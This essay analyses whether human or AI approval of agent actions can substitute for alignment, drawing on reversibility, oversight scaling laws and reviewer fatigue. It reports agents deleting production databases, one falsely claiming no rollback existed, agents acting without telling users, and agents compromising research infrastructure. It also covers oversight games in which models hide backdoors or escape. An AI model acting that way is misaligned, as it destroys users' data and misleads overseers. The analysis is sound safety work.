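Sign-off was supposed to mean that the company didn't have to establish that its agent was reliably aligned. With an AI approver, the residual harm rate is still p(1−d), but d now depends on another AI system. The company has to establish that this system keeps rejecting harmful actions across the conditions in which people use it, which is nearly what it would have had to establish about the agent without sign-off.

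Moving the requirement can still be worthwhile, because the approver has an easier job. It only answers yes or no, checking an action is often easier than coming up with it, and it needs no access to the database. An AI approver is also much easier to test than an employee. Confirming a 99% catch rate with 300 planted harmful deletions takes days of an employee's attention, but an AI approver can review them in minutes, and it can review 30,000 if the company can come up with that many.

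The tests only cover the kinds of harm that someone thought to include. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, planted instructions, and aims of its own. It tuned the approver on examples of the first two, and says it doesn't currently see the last one in practice. Using a similar model as the approver is most worrying in that last case, because whatever gave the agent its bad aims may have given the approver the same ones. The approver would then allow actions that serve those aims, even if it recognized that they were dangerous.

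Suppose that nine in ten of an agent's harmful proposals are ordinary errors, and the approver catches 89% of these. The rest come from a flaw that both models share, so the approver catches none of them. Overall, it catches about 80% of harmful proposals. Adding more copies of the approver could raise that to 90% at most. To catch more, the company would need a check without that flaw, such as a person or a fixed rule in ordinary software.

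## Reversible and irreversible stakes

Every reviewer considered so far, human or AI, lets some harmful actions through. How much that matters depends on whether someone can undo them. If the database company's employee approves a bad deletion at ten o'clock and a colleague restores the record at eleven, the company has lost an hour of someone's time. The sixth premise assumes that most mistakes are like this one.

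### What counts as undoing an action

An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects at acceptable cost before the harm spreads. To judge this, a company has to know what it would recover, who could recover it, what that would cost, and how long they would have. The answers differ a lot between four common mistakes.

| The agent's mistake | What someone can undo | Who can do it | Cost | Time limit |
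|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a file that has a backup | The deletion, but not the loss of later edits | Anyone with access to the backup | Minutes, plus redoing those edits | Until the backup expires |
| Leaks a secret | A password's usefulness, but not anyone's knowledge of a fact | The company, for a password | Minutes for a password | Until someone uses it |
| Pays the wrong person | The loss, if the money comes back | The recipient or a bank | Anything from a phone call to a lawsuit | Often until the recipient moves the money |
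| Damages the company's reputation | The offending post, but not what readers think | Nobody directly | Possibly years of good conduct | Usually too late already |

Only the deleted file is clearly reversible. A leaked password is reversible if the company replaces it before anyone uses it, but a leaked medical record is not. A payment to a regular supplier is reversible in practice, but one to a fraudster usually isn't, even though the agent may issue the same command for both.

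A refund is a new payment that makes up for an earlier one, which engineers call a compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems in which a language model writes such actions in advance, and software runs them in reverse order if the task fails. Some of these actions compensate for very little. For an email that has already gone out, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests only a follow-up message. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or when its cost is prohibitive, so whether an action is reversible can depend on what the company can afford. The paper also notes that an operator can always remove information from an agent's context, but can undo only some of the agent's effects on the world. If the agent has emailed a customer's diagnosis to a stranger, the stranger still has it after the operator clears the agent's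 context.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. Some of these mechanisms only restore the agent's own memory, and ones that undo a payment or a deletion are rarer still.

The same tool can be reversible in one use and irreversible in another, so a company can't just sort its tools into those two groups. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility, using rules that also depend on what the agent asks the tool to do. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 had built-in labels that implied a different class. Their ratings are drafts, and an AI-assisted reviewer agreed with only about half of those it checked.

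Even so, in recorded runs, a gate based on the classes would have stopped the relevant action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action. A rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have stopped it in 18. The gate added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. In separate experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on whether the software had saved the earlier state, what had changed since, and which method the researchers used to restore it.

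The route by which an agent deletes something can matter just as much. In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave users 48 hours to undo deletions made through its dashboard, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and now holds deletions for 48 hours on both routes, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

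### A database that only Amazon could restore

Alexey Grigorev runs a platform for online courses in data engineering. On the night of February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He tells the story in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata, 2026).

The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a list of the ones it manages. Grigorev had put the new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers and left Terraform's list on the old one. Without the list, Terraform started building everything from scratch. Grigorev noticed how many resources it was creating and stopped it.

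He then told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old list over, and the agent replaced the current one with it, which he didn't notice. The list now included the live course platform. The agent wrote that it would run "terraform destroy" because removing the resources with the tool that had created them would be cleaner and simpler. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he didn't stop it. The command removed the platform's network and servers, along with the database that held two and a half years of students' work.

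Grigorev looked for the nightly backups, but the command had deleted those too. He contacted Amazon and upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reported the deletion and the recovery.

Grigorev had daily backups, so before that night he would presumably have said that deleting his database was reversible. Afterward he knew that only Amazon could reverse it, and that he was lucky Amazon still had a copy.

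Grigorev was monitoring the agent live rather than approving its actions, because it didn't wait for an answer. But a permission prompt with the same explanation would probably not have saved the database, since Grigorev read the explanation and agreed with it. A list of everything the command was about to destroy might have saved it.

The review and the backups also failed together. Suppose a company's reviewer misses 10% of harmful deletions and its backups fail 5% of the time. If the two failures are unrelated, only 0.5% of harmful deletions are both approved and permanent. But if the deletions the reviewer misses also remove the backups, as this one did, the figure is 10%.

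Grigorev now keeps some backups where Terraform can't delete them. Every night, software restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He also reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

A company can't rely on an AI agent to report correctly whether its actions are reversible. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). According to SaaStr, which owned the data, the agent said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that no rollback was possible. The claim was false and nearly prevented the recovery.

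### How people and agents treat recoverable actions

The October 2026 study *Let the Agent Do It?* asked software practitioners which permissions they give to agents. The researchers interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the whole C drive, although it was working in a confined environment. When an agent asks to delete something, this interviewee asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand. They also rely on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes.

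In the survey, 69.2% of respondents said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. In comparison, 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Respondents may have had several reasons, including company rules, but we would expect this difference if they were considering what they could undo, since deleted files can sometimes be restored and leaked data can't be made secret again.

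Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access. But reading a file can have effects that can't be undone, even though it leaves the file unchanged. If the file contains a password and the model runs on another company's servers, the agent sends the password to those servers as soon as it reads the file.

The researchers conclude that practitioners consider whether they can undo an action as well as its type. They recommend that permission prompts show whether and how an action can be reversed, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when it can't. They did not test such a prompt. Reviewers might pay less attention to anything labeled reversible, and a label on Grigorev's database would probably have been wrong. The findings also rest on volunteers' memories of their own behavior.

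Some agents are also less careful when an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents with tools that returned incomplete information, then repeated some of the tests with an action that the user could undo. In one test, four of the 13 agents were 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act without asking when the action was reversible. That could be sensible if the agents told the user what they had done, because the user could then undo it. But in another test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted left the user uninformed at least half the time.

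### When review pays for itself

Suppose the database agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which is harmful. Reviewing them all costs $500, and the employee catches 90% of harmful actions. The expected cost depends on whether the company can repair the harm.

| The harm | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with review |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to repair | $200 | $500 + 10% of $200 = $520 |
| Irreparable loss of $10,000 | $10,000 | $500 + 10% of $10,000 = $1,500 |

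If someone can repair the damage for $200, the company saves money by dropping the review and fixing the mistake. If the loss is permanent, the review saves $8,500. The review breaks even when the harm is about $556, or about $3,700 if the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

Advance review is most valuable where nobody can undo mistakes, but the argument for sign-off is weakest there, because the sixth premise is false and every harmful action the reviewer misses does its full damage. Sign-off is safest where people can undo mistakes, since a miss does little damage, but a company then has the least need to review actions in advance.

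Sign-off can still be well worth adding as a safeguard for irreversible actions, since it saves $8,500 for $500. It does less well as a substitute for a better agent. The expensive agent, which proposes one harmful deletion in 100,000, would have an expected loss of $100 over the same 1,000 actions without review, so the company should be willing to pay up to $1,400 more for it per 1,000 actions.

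Expected costs also understate the problem if a single loss would close the company. Even with the review, the chance of at least one such loss over 10,000 actions is about 63%.

Making the action reversible may cost less than reviewing it. Suppose that keeping deleted records for 30 days costs $100 per 1,000 actions and turns the $10,000 loss into a $200 repair. The expected cost without any review is then $300. But the records can be restored only if someone notices the mistake within 30 days. If people notice only half of the bad deletions in time, the expected cost rises to $5,200. Adding the $500 review would lower it to $1,110, so the company would want both.

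Another option is to spend the reviewer's time only on irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. If the same share held for the database company's agent, eight of its 1,000 actions would be irreversible, and the $500 would cover more than $60 of review for each.

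The 0.8% is a rough estimate. A Claude model made the classifications, some of the actions may have been simulated, and nearly half came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. Anthropic also looked at each action in isolation, so a series of reversible steps with an irreversible result would not have counted. If the company's filter wrongly labels an action reversible, nobody reviews it.

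### Christiano's low-stakes setting

If every mistake is easy to repair, a company can let an AI system make mistakes and train it on the results. Christiano, who proposed the approval-directed agent, says this works in *low-stakes* situations, where people care very little about any small number of decisions. In those situations, only the system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

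Let S be the most that any one decision can matter, which is the difference in value between its best and worst outcomes if the system behaves well from then on. Let L be the retraining delay, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the system to fall short of a well-aligned one, in total, by no more than a constant times

S × L × √T.

The total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks. Suppose S is $200, L is 100 decisions and the constant is 1. The average shortfall is then at most $20 per decision over a million decisions, and $2 over a hundred million. If one decision could cost $10 million, the bound after a hundred million decisions would still be $100,000 per decision, which is too high to be reassuring. The bound is useful only if S × L, roughly the damage the system can do before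 retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake.

The square root comes from a standard result about systems that learn through many small corrections. The result applies to simpler problems than training a neural network, and Christiano has only an informal argument that something similar holds for neural networks. He also assumes that someone can score every decision correctly, in order to separate the problem of giving a system the right objective from that of making sure it never fails badly in a rare situation.

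In a low-stakes setting, nobody has to approve actions in advance. The database company could let the agent delete records, keep them restorable, and have the employee grade the deletions afterward. The employee could take as much time as they needed, but would still need the ability and the information to recognize a bad deletion.

Christiano warns that low stakes for each decision don't make the whole situation safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people couldn't understand what AI systems were doing, the systems could still do enormous damage there through a thousand small steps. Unlike a cumulative violation within one task, this kind of harm may leave no single log or plan that a reviewer could check.

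Suppose the database agent shortens the notes on a few customers every day. Each edit looks harmless, and the company can undo it for 30 days. Three years later, nobody at the company knows why its oldest customers get special terms, and the notes that explained the terms can't be restored. Christiano's bound wouldn't have protected the company, because the bound holds only if the scores are correct, and the employee had scored every edit as harmless.

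### Learning when one mistake is too many

When a single mistake can do irreparable harm, reducing the average risk over time is little use. Plaut and colleagues, whose agent can ask a mentor for help, use "catastrophe" for any such harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. They require the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's, not just the average, to approach zero. In general, an agent that asks for help less and less often can't meet this standard and, in the worst case, almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

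The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action. The mentor's answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks therefore has to guess in most sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 times. In a typical version of this example, each wrong action carries no more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and a reviewer looking at any one of them would probably call the risk acceptable. But the agent's chance of making all million decisions without a catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

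The exception is a mentor whose decision rule is simple enough for the agent to learn. The agent keeps a set of candidate rules and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor in unfamiliar situations, and occasionally at random to test the candidate rules.

A useful agent has to do more than avoid catastrophe. The 2025 extension, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has two buttons. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it can learn only by trying, it has no safe way to choose, but it can find out which button is better by asking a mentor once.

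Many earlier results avoided this problem by assuming that someone periodically resets the agent or that it can always recover from a mistake. Some measured only the agent's performance after its mistakes, so an irreversible mistake did not necessarily lower its score. The extension allows no resets and compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place. It proves that under similar conditions the agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while the rate at which it asks questions falls toward zero.

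The agent's questions may take a long time to become rare. Ignoring constant factors, the bound allows about 32,000 questions over a million decisions if one number is enough to describe a situation. If a description takes ten numbers, the bound allows about 534,000, so the agent could ask about more than half of its decisions.

The method also requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody has, and the researchers say it isn't ready for practical use. Two customer records might be identical except that one contains a note saying a court has ordered the company to keep it. An agent that had already deleted the other record, and missed the importance of the note, would treat deleting this one as familiar and go ahead without asking.

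Both results guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses where no such mentor exists.

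## Which condition fails first as AI systems grow more capable

A reviewer who is good enough for today's agent may not be good enough for a more capable one. Suppose the database company needs a catch rate of 90%, and its employee achieves 95%. If the company installs a more capable agent every few months, the employee's catch rate may eventually drop below 90%, so the company would want to know which condition is likely to fail first.

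### What counts as failing

Sign-off fails as a substitute for alignment at the earliest point where the catch rate the reviewer attains drops below the catch rate the company needs. To catch a harmful deletion, the employee has to get a true description of it, read it, have the facts that reveal the harm, recognize the harm, and then reject the deletion despite the agent's recommendation. The catch rate is therefore a product:

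d = share truly described × share read × share with enough information × share recognized × share rejected,

where each share counts only the harmful deletions that passed the step before. Since d can't be higher than its smallest factor, a premise has clearly failed once its own share is below the needed catch rate. If the employee reads only 80% of the requests, perfect skill and information won't get them to 90%.

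The premises can also fail together. If each of the five shares is 97%, all of them are above 90%, but d is only 86%. No premise has failed first in that case, so the company should improve whichever is cheapest to improve.

The needed catch rate, 1 − q/p, also changes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a similar "oversight gap" in AI research between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. Suppose the agent's harmful-proposal rate p is 1 in 1,000 and the company can tolerate a residual harm rate q of 1 in 10,000. The employee must then catch 90% of harmful proposals. If a better agent halves p, the employee needs to catch only 80%, so greater capability can help sign-off succeed. But suppose p stays at 1 in 1,000 and the company lets the agent handle payments, where each miss costs ten times as much. The company can then tolerate only 1 in 100,000, which requires a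 catch rate of 99%, and an employee who still catches 90% falls short.

### Three changes that people call capability

Zhu and Cai point out that people call an AI system "more agentic" for different reasons, such as a stronger model, better software around it, or access to more consequential systems. Each of these can occur without the others. For example, a company can give a weak model broad credentials. When assessing human approval, it helps to separate three changes.

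The number of actions each person has to approve can grow if models become faster or cheaper, even if they don't become smarter. This mainly weakens the premise that people have enough time to review each action.

As AI systems grow more capable, their actions can become harder to judge. Reviewers then have more trouble recognizing harm. They are also less likely to have the information they need, because when a decision draws on more documents, the relevant material is harder to fit on a screen. Eventually their judgment becomes less independent too, since a reviewer who can't follow an action has little to go on except the agent's recommendation.

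The agent can also get wider access to the world. This makes mistakes harder to undo, and every new tool is another route that the approval gate has to cover.

In discussing AI risk generally, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that even limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. Human sign-off may therefore fail for reasons other than the difficulty of the actions, well before AI becomes smarter than its overseers.

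### How long agents work alone

The number of actions per person is growing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Before June, its agents ran for less time in total than its people worked. If each agent proposed one action a minute, a researcher who had to approve them all would have about 19 seconds for each and no time for anything else.

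People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents finished 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that the agents finished these tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

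Ordinary users also delegate long tasks. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated how long the tasks would take, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their queries. People who aren't developers are the fastest-growing group of users, so the typical reviewer may be getting less able to judge a command while the tasks get longer.

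In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

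Fewer interventions may mean fewer mistakes, so these figures don't show that people are catching a smaller share of them. More worryingly, in agents that Anthropic's customers built, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where there is presumably more to judge. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

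### When the overseer is weaker than the system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI models can oversee stronger ones. They had models of different abilities play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

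1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. The researchers then compared each model's ratings in these games with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

| Game | The Houdini's aim | Effect of higher general ability | Estimated oversight success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate enough villagers without being identified | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
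| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious flaw in a program | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly changed | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge would be right half the time by guessing. All four estimates fall further as the gap widens.

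Backdoor Code is the game most like approving an agent's commands. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Guards caught their working backdoors about as often as those of weaker Houdinis, so greater capability raised p and left d roughly unchanged. An overseer in that position fails because the needed catch rate rises, even though the flaws are no harder to recognize.

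In the other three games, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. This is encouraging for approval by AI systems, which a company can upgrade every few months, but less so for approval by human reviewers, whose abilities don't improve that quickly.

Every Guard was an AI model, so these numbers aren't human catch rates, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The Houdinis were prompted to be deceptive. The models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published the same measurements for this year's models.

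### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

A human reviewer may even get worse at the job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents degrades the abilities it requires. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare moment when they have to take over.

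They cite research from several fields in which people who relied on automation lost skills, became less vigilant or thought less critically. In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity. In another, experienced developers felt distant from the code they had to review and assumed it was correct if it passed its tests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

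Most of this evidence is about people who use AI to do a task, not people who spend years approving its actions. Lower brain connectivity while writing an essay doesn't show that a skill was lost, and the programming experiments tested whether learners gained a skill, not whether experts kept one. The concern is still plausible, because if the database company's employee hasn't merged two customer records by hand for three years, they may no longer notice what makes a merge dangerous.

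Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve requests that are confidently worded and easy to skim. Training on those approvals teaches the agent to write more such requests, which makes reviewers even less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, the first of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This reply seems too strong, because people do adapt somewhat. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do.

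Better tools will probably solve only part of the problem, because people need critical thinking to use an explanation well, and no interface removes the tiredness of a long session. But an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which better evidence cut unsafe approvals by more than half, suggests that tools can still help a lot.

The last objection is that alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the preferences of exhausted reviewers would reward systems for exhausting them. The objection also doesn't support using human approval as a substitute for alignment, because a company with a reliably aligned agent wouldn't need a substitute.

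Tiredness can push an employee's attention below the needed level within a morning, long before a decline in skill would show up in the company's tests. The employee may recover from tiredness overnight, but regaining a lost skill takes retraining.

### A coding agent with hundreds of prompts a day

A programmer who gets 400 permission prompts a day and spends 20 seconds on each would need a little over two hours to answer them. The programmer could find the time but would have trouble staying attentive. Attention was also the problem for Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who rejected only about 17% of plainly dangerous commands even early in a session.

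Attention probably fails before the first premise does, even though many people turn the prompts off. In Anthropic's February figures, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But Zhong and colleagues concluded from their damage reports that too many prompts drive people to turn them off, which suggests that attention had already failed. People who turn the prompts off from the start were never approving each action.

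The first failure has already happened with coding agents that weren't very capable. More capable agents make the problem worse by proposing more actions. Cutting the prompts from 400 to 200 probably wouldn't fix it, since the testers did badly within their first few dozen prompts.

If a filter cut the prompts to five a day and the programmer read each one, the information condition would probably fail next. This happened in the damage report about a setup script, where the prompt didn't show what the script would do.

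### A payments agent with five large transfers a day

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and an accountant approves five transfers a day, averaging $200,000. The accountant has plenty of time to check each one. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails the agent a new account number, and the agent proposes paying the next invoice to that account. The approval prompt shows the right supplier, the right amount and a valid invoice.

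The accountant knows what fraud looks like, but the prompt doesn't mention that the account number is new, so the information condition fails. If the company adds the old account number to the prompt, the accountant may still approve because the agent has noted that it checked the new number against the supplier's latest email. The independence condition then fails, because the accountant is relying on the same fraudulent email as the agent.

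Calling the supplier on a number the company already had would fix both. Five five-minute calls a day take about 104 hours a year, which costs about $5,200 at $50 an hour. If 1 in 1,000 transfers is fraudulent, the company would lose an average of $250,000 a year without review, so the calls pay for themselves if they raise the share of fraudulent transfers caught by a little over two percentage points.

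The accountant's attention could fail even with so few requests. At that rate, the accountant would see a fraudulent transfer about once every 200 working days and might stop making the calls. A more capable agent would match invoices more accurately, so the calls would seem even more pointless and the accountant would be more tempted to skip them. To guard against this, the company can have its software hold each transfer until a second person confirms that the call was made.

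Transfers don't become much harder to judge as AI systems grow more capable, because each one still has a payee, an amount and a reason. This ordering is based on reasoning rather than measured catch rates, but it suggests that sign-off on transfers could keep working for a long time if the company pays for the calls.

### A research agent whose results few people can judge

The time condition may fail before the recognition condition, even when only a handful of experts can follow an agent's research. Suppose three people can judge the agent's results, each needs ten working days per result, and the agent produces one result every working day. The three experts can check only three of every ten results, even if they never miss an error in the ones they check.

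Bodkin and colleagues think volume is the more urgent danger at AI companies. They expect the amount of AI-written code and experiments to overwhelm human oversight long before the work is beyond what experts can understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that output had grown in leading open-source AI projects while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. Reviewers may have commented less because the code had improved, which is also a possible explanation in the study by Yu and colleagues.

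Independence can fail early too. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. When the agent favored an option that the researchers had assigned at random, the analysts chose it 86% of the time. If there had been two options and the agent had no influence, we would expect about half. The analysts weren't necessarily wrong, because such questions often have more than one reasonable answer, but they mostly followed the agent even though they had the expertise to decide for themselves. Choices like what to measure can determine what a study finds, so a reviewer who leaves them to the agent leaves much of the work unreviewed.

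Recognition therefore fails first only if an expert would miss the flaw even with plenty of time and no suggestion from the agent. This is hard to test, since people often lack a skill partly because they haven't had time to learn it. After a month of study, someone on the team may understand a result that baffled everyone at first.

A true failure of recognition is the hardest to repair, because the reviewer can't tell which facts are missing from the prompt and has no independent view to compare with the agent's. Filtering out routine requests won't help, and neither will making sure the reviewer is well rested.

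### Access and reversibility

Whether someone can undo a mistake depends mostly on what the agent has access to. If a coding agent works on a copy of the project, the programmer can throw the copy away, but if it has a password for the live database, a mistake may be permanent. A $200,000 transfer to a fraudster is equally hard to recover whether a highly capable agent or a simple script sent it.

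The sixth premise is easier to protect than the others because a company can take away a password in minutes, but it can't easily make its reviewers more skilled or a stronger model easier to follow. Zhu and Cai recommend letting an agent do more only where there is evidence that its authority is limited, that failures are detected and that recovery is safe.

The exception is an agent capable enough to get access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments before restoring it with more restrictions. Capability then determines access, and the first premise fails along with the sixth, because an agent that can break into a system doesn't need anyone to approve what it does there. The company's tests of the reviewer might not reveal the problem, since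 the reviewer could still be catching 95% of the planted deletions.

### Better support for reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep reviewers capable. Besides planting errors and having people record their own view first, they suggest enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and regular practice without AI, which is one of the few remedies for lost skill. Most of the list comes from research on other kinds of automation, so it is unclear how much each measure would help with agents. Users may also dislike designs that make them think harder, and tracking how attentively people review is a form of workplace surveillance.

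For AI research, Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits". Independent experts pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, where those people must explain the work without AI assistance. If nobody can explain an important part, any release that depends on it has to wait until somebody can.

The auditors wouldn't need to check everything. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and if only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Unlike an approval in a log, an audit directly tests whether someone could have recognized a problem, though it doesn't make the work easier to understand. The proposal still needs a pilot at an AI company.

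### Fewer and better-placed checkpoints

If human attention fails first, the natural remedy is to ask for it less often. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats oversight as a burden and examines when to use it. Its main result is a proof that minimal oversight is compatible with safety under certain conditions.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to be moving in this direction on their own. They approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action.

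But users can interrupt a harmful action only if they are watching when it happens. Most interruptions don't seem to be about harm. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time.

The agent can also choose the checkpoints. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. This is useful, but a company that depends on it is trusting the agent to detect when it might do harm. The company is safer setting the checkpoints itself, for example before any payment to a new account or any deletion of the last copy of a file. This would help the programmer with 400 prompts a great deal, but it would help less with the research agent, because a well-placed checkpoint doesn't make a result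 easier to judge.

### Automatic approval and stronger overseers

An AI approver can handle any number of requests without getting tired, so it can keep up as the number of actions per person grows, but the company then has to trust the approver. Some companies seem to have become more cautious about this kind of automation. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of organizations that use autonomous agents. The share that allowed some changes to live systems on the basis of automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, was 75% in July and 56% in August. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey.

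As agents take on harder actions, the approver may have to improve too, though it doesn't always need to be stronger than the agent. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares how well different models detect each other's wrong answers. On a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family did as well as a much stronger one. On open-ended trivia questions, a stronger checker did better. These were ordinary errors, and an agent trying to get a harmful action approved might be harder to catch.

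Engels and colleagues studied a way to build stronger overseers in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and the task gives an overseer a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. By the Elo formula, direct oversight of the final system succeeds 24% of the time. If oversight instead proceeds in four stages, each with a system 200 points stronger than its overseer, each stage succeeds 91% of the time and all four succeed 68% of the time.

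The stages help only because the task favors the overseer. If it favors neither side, a single stage across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, and splitting the gap into two stages lowers that to 6%. Developers therefore need tasks on which catching a harmful action is easier than getting away with one, and Backdoor Code favored the overseer less as the models improved.

Even a good oversight process can fail if developers repeat it often enough. If it has a 10% chance of failing with each new generation of AI, the chance that it has never failed drops below half by the seventh generation. With a new generation every three months, that takes 21 months.
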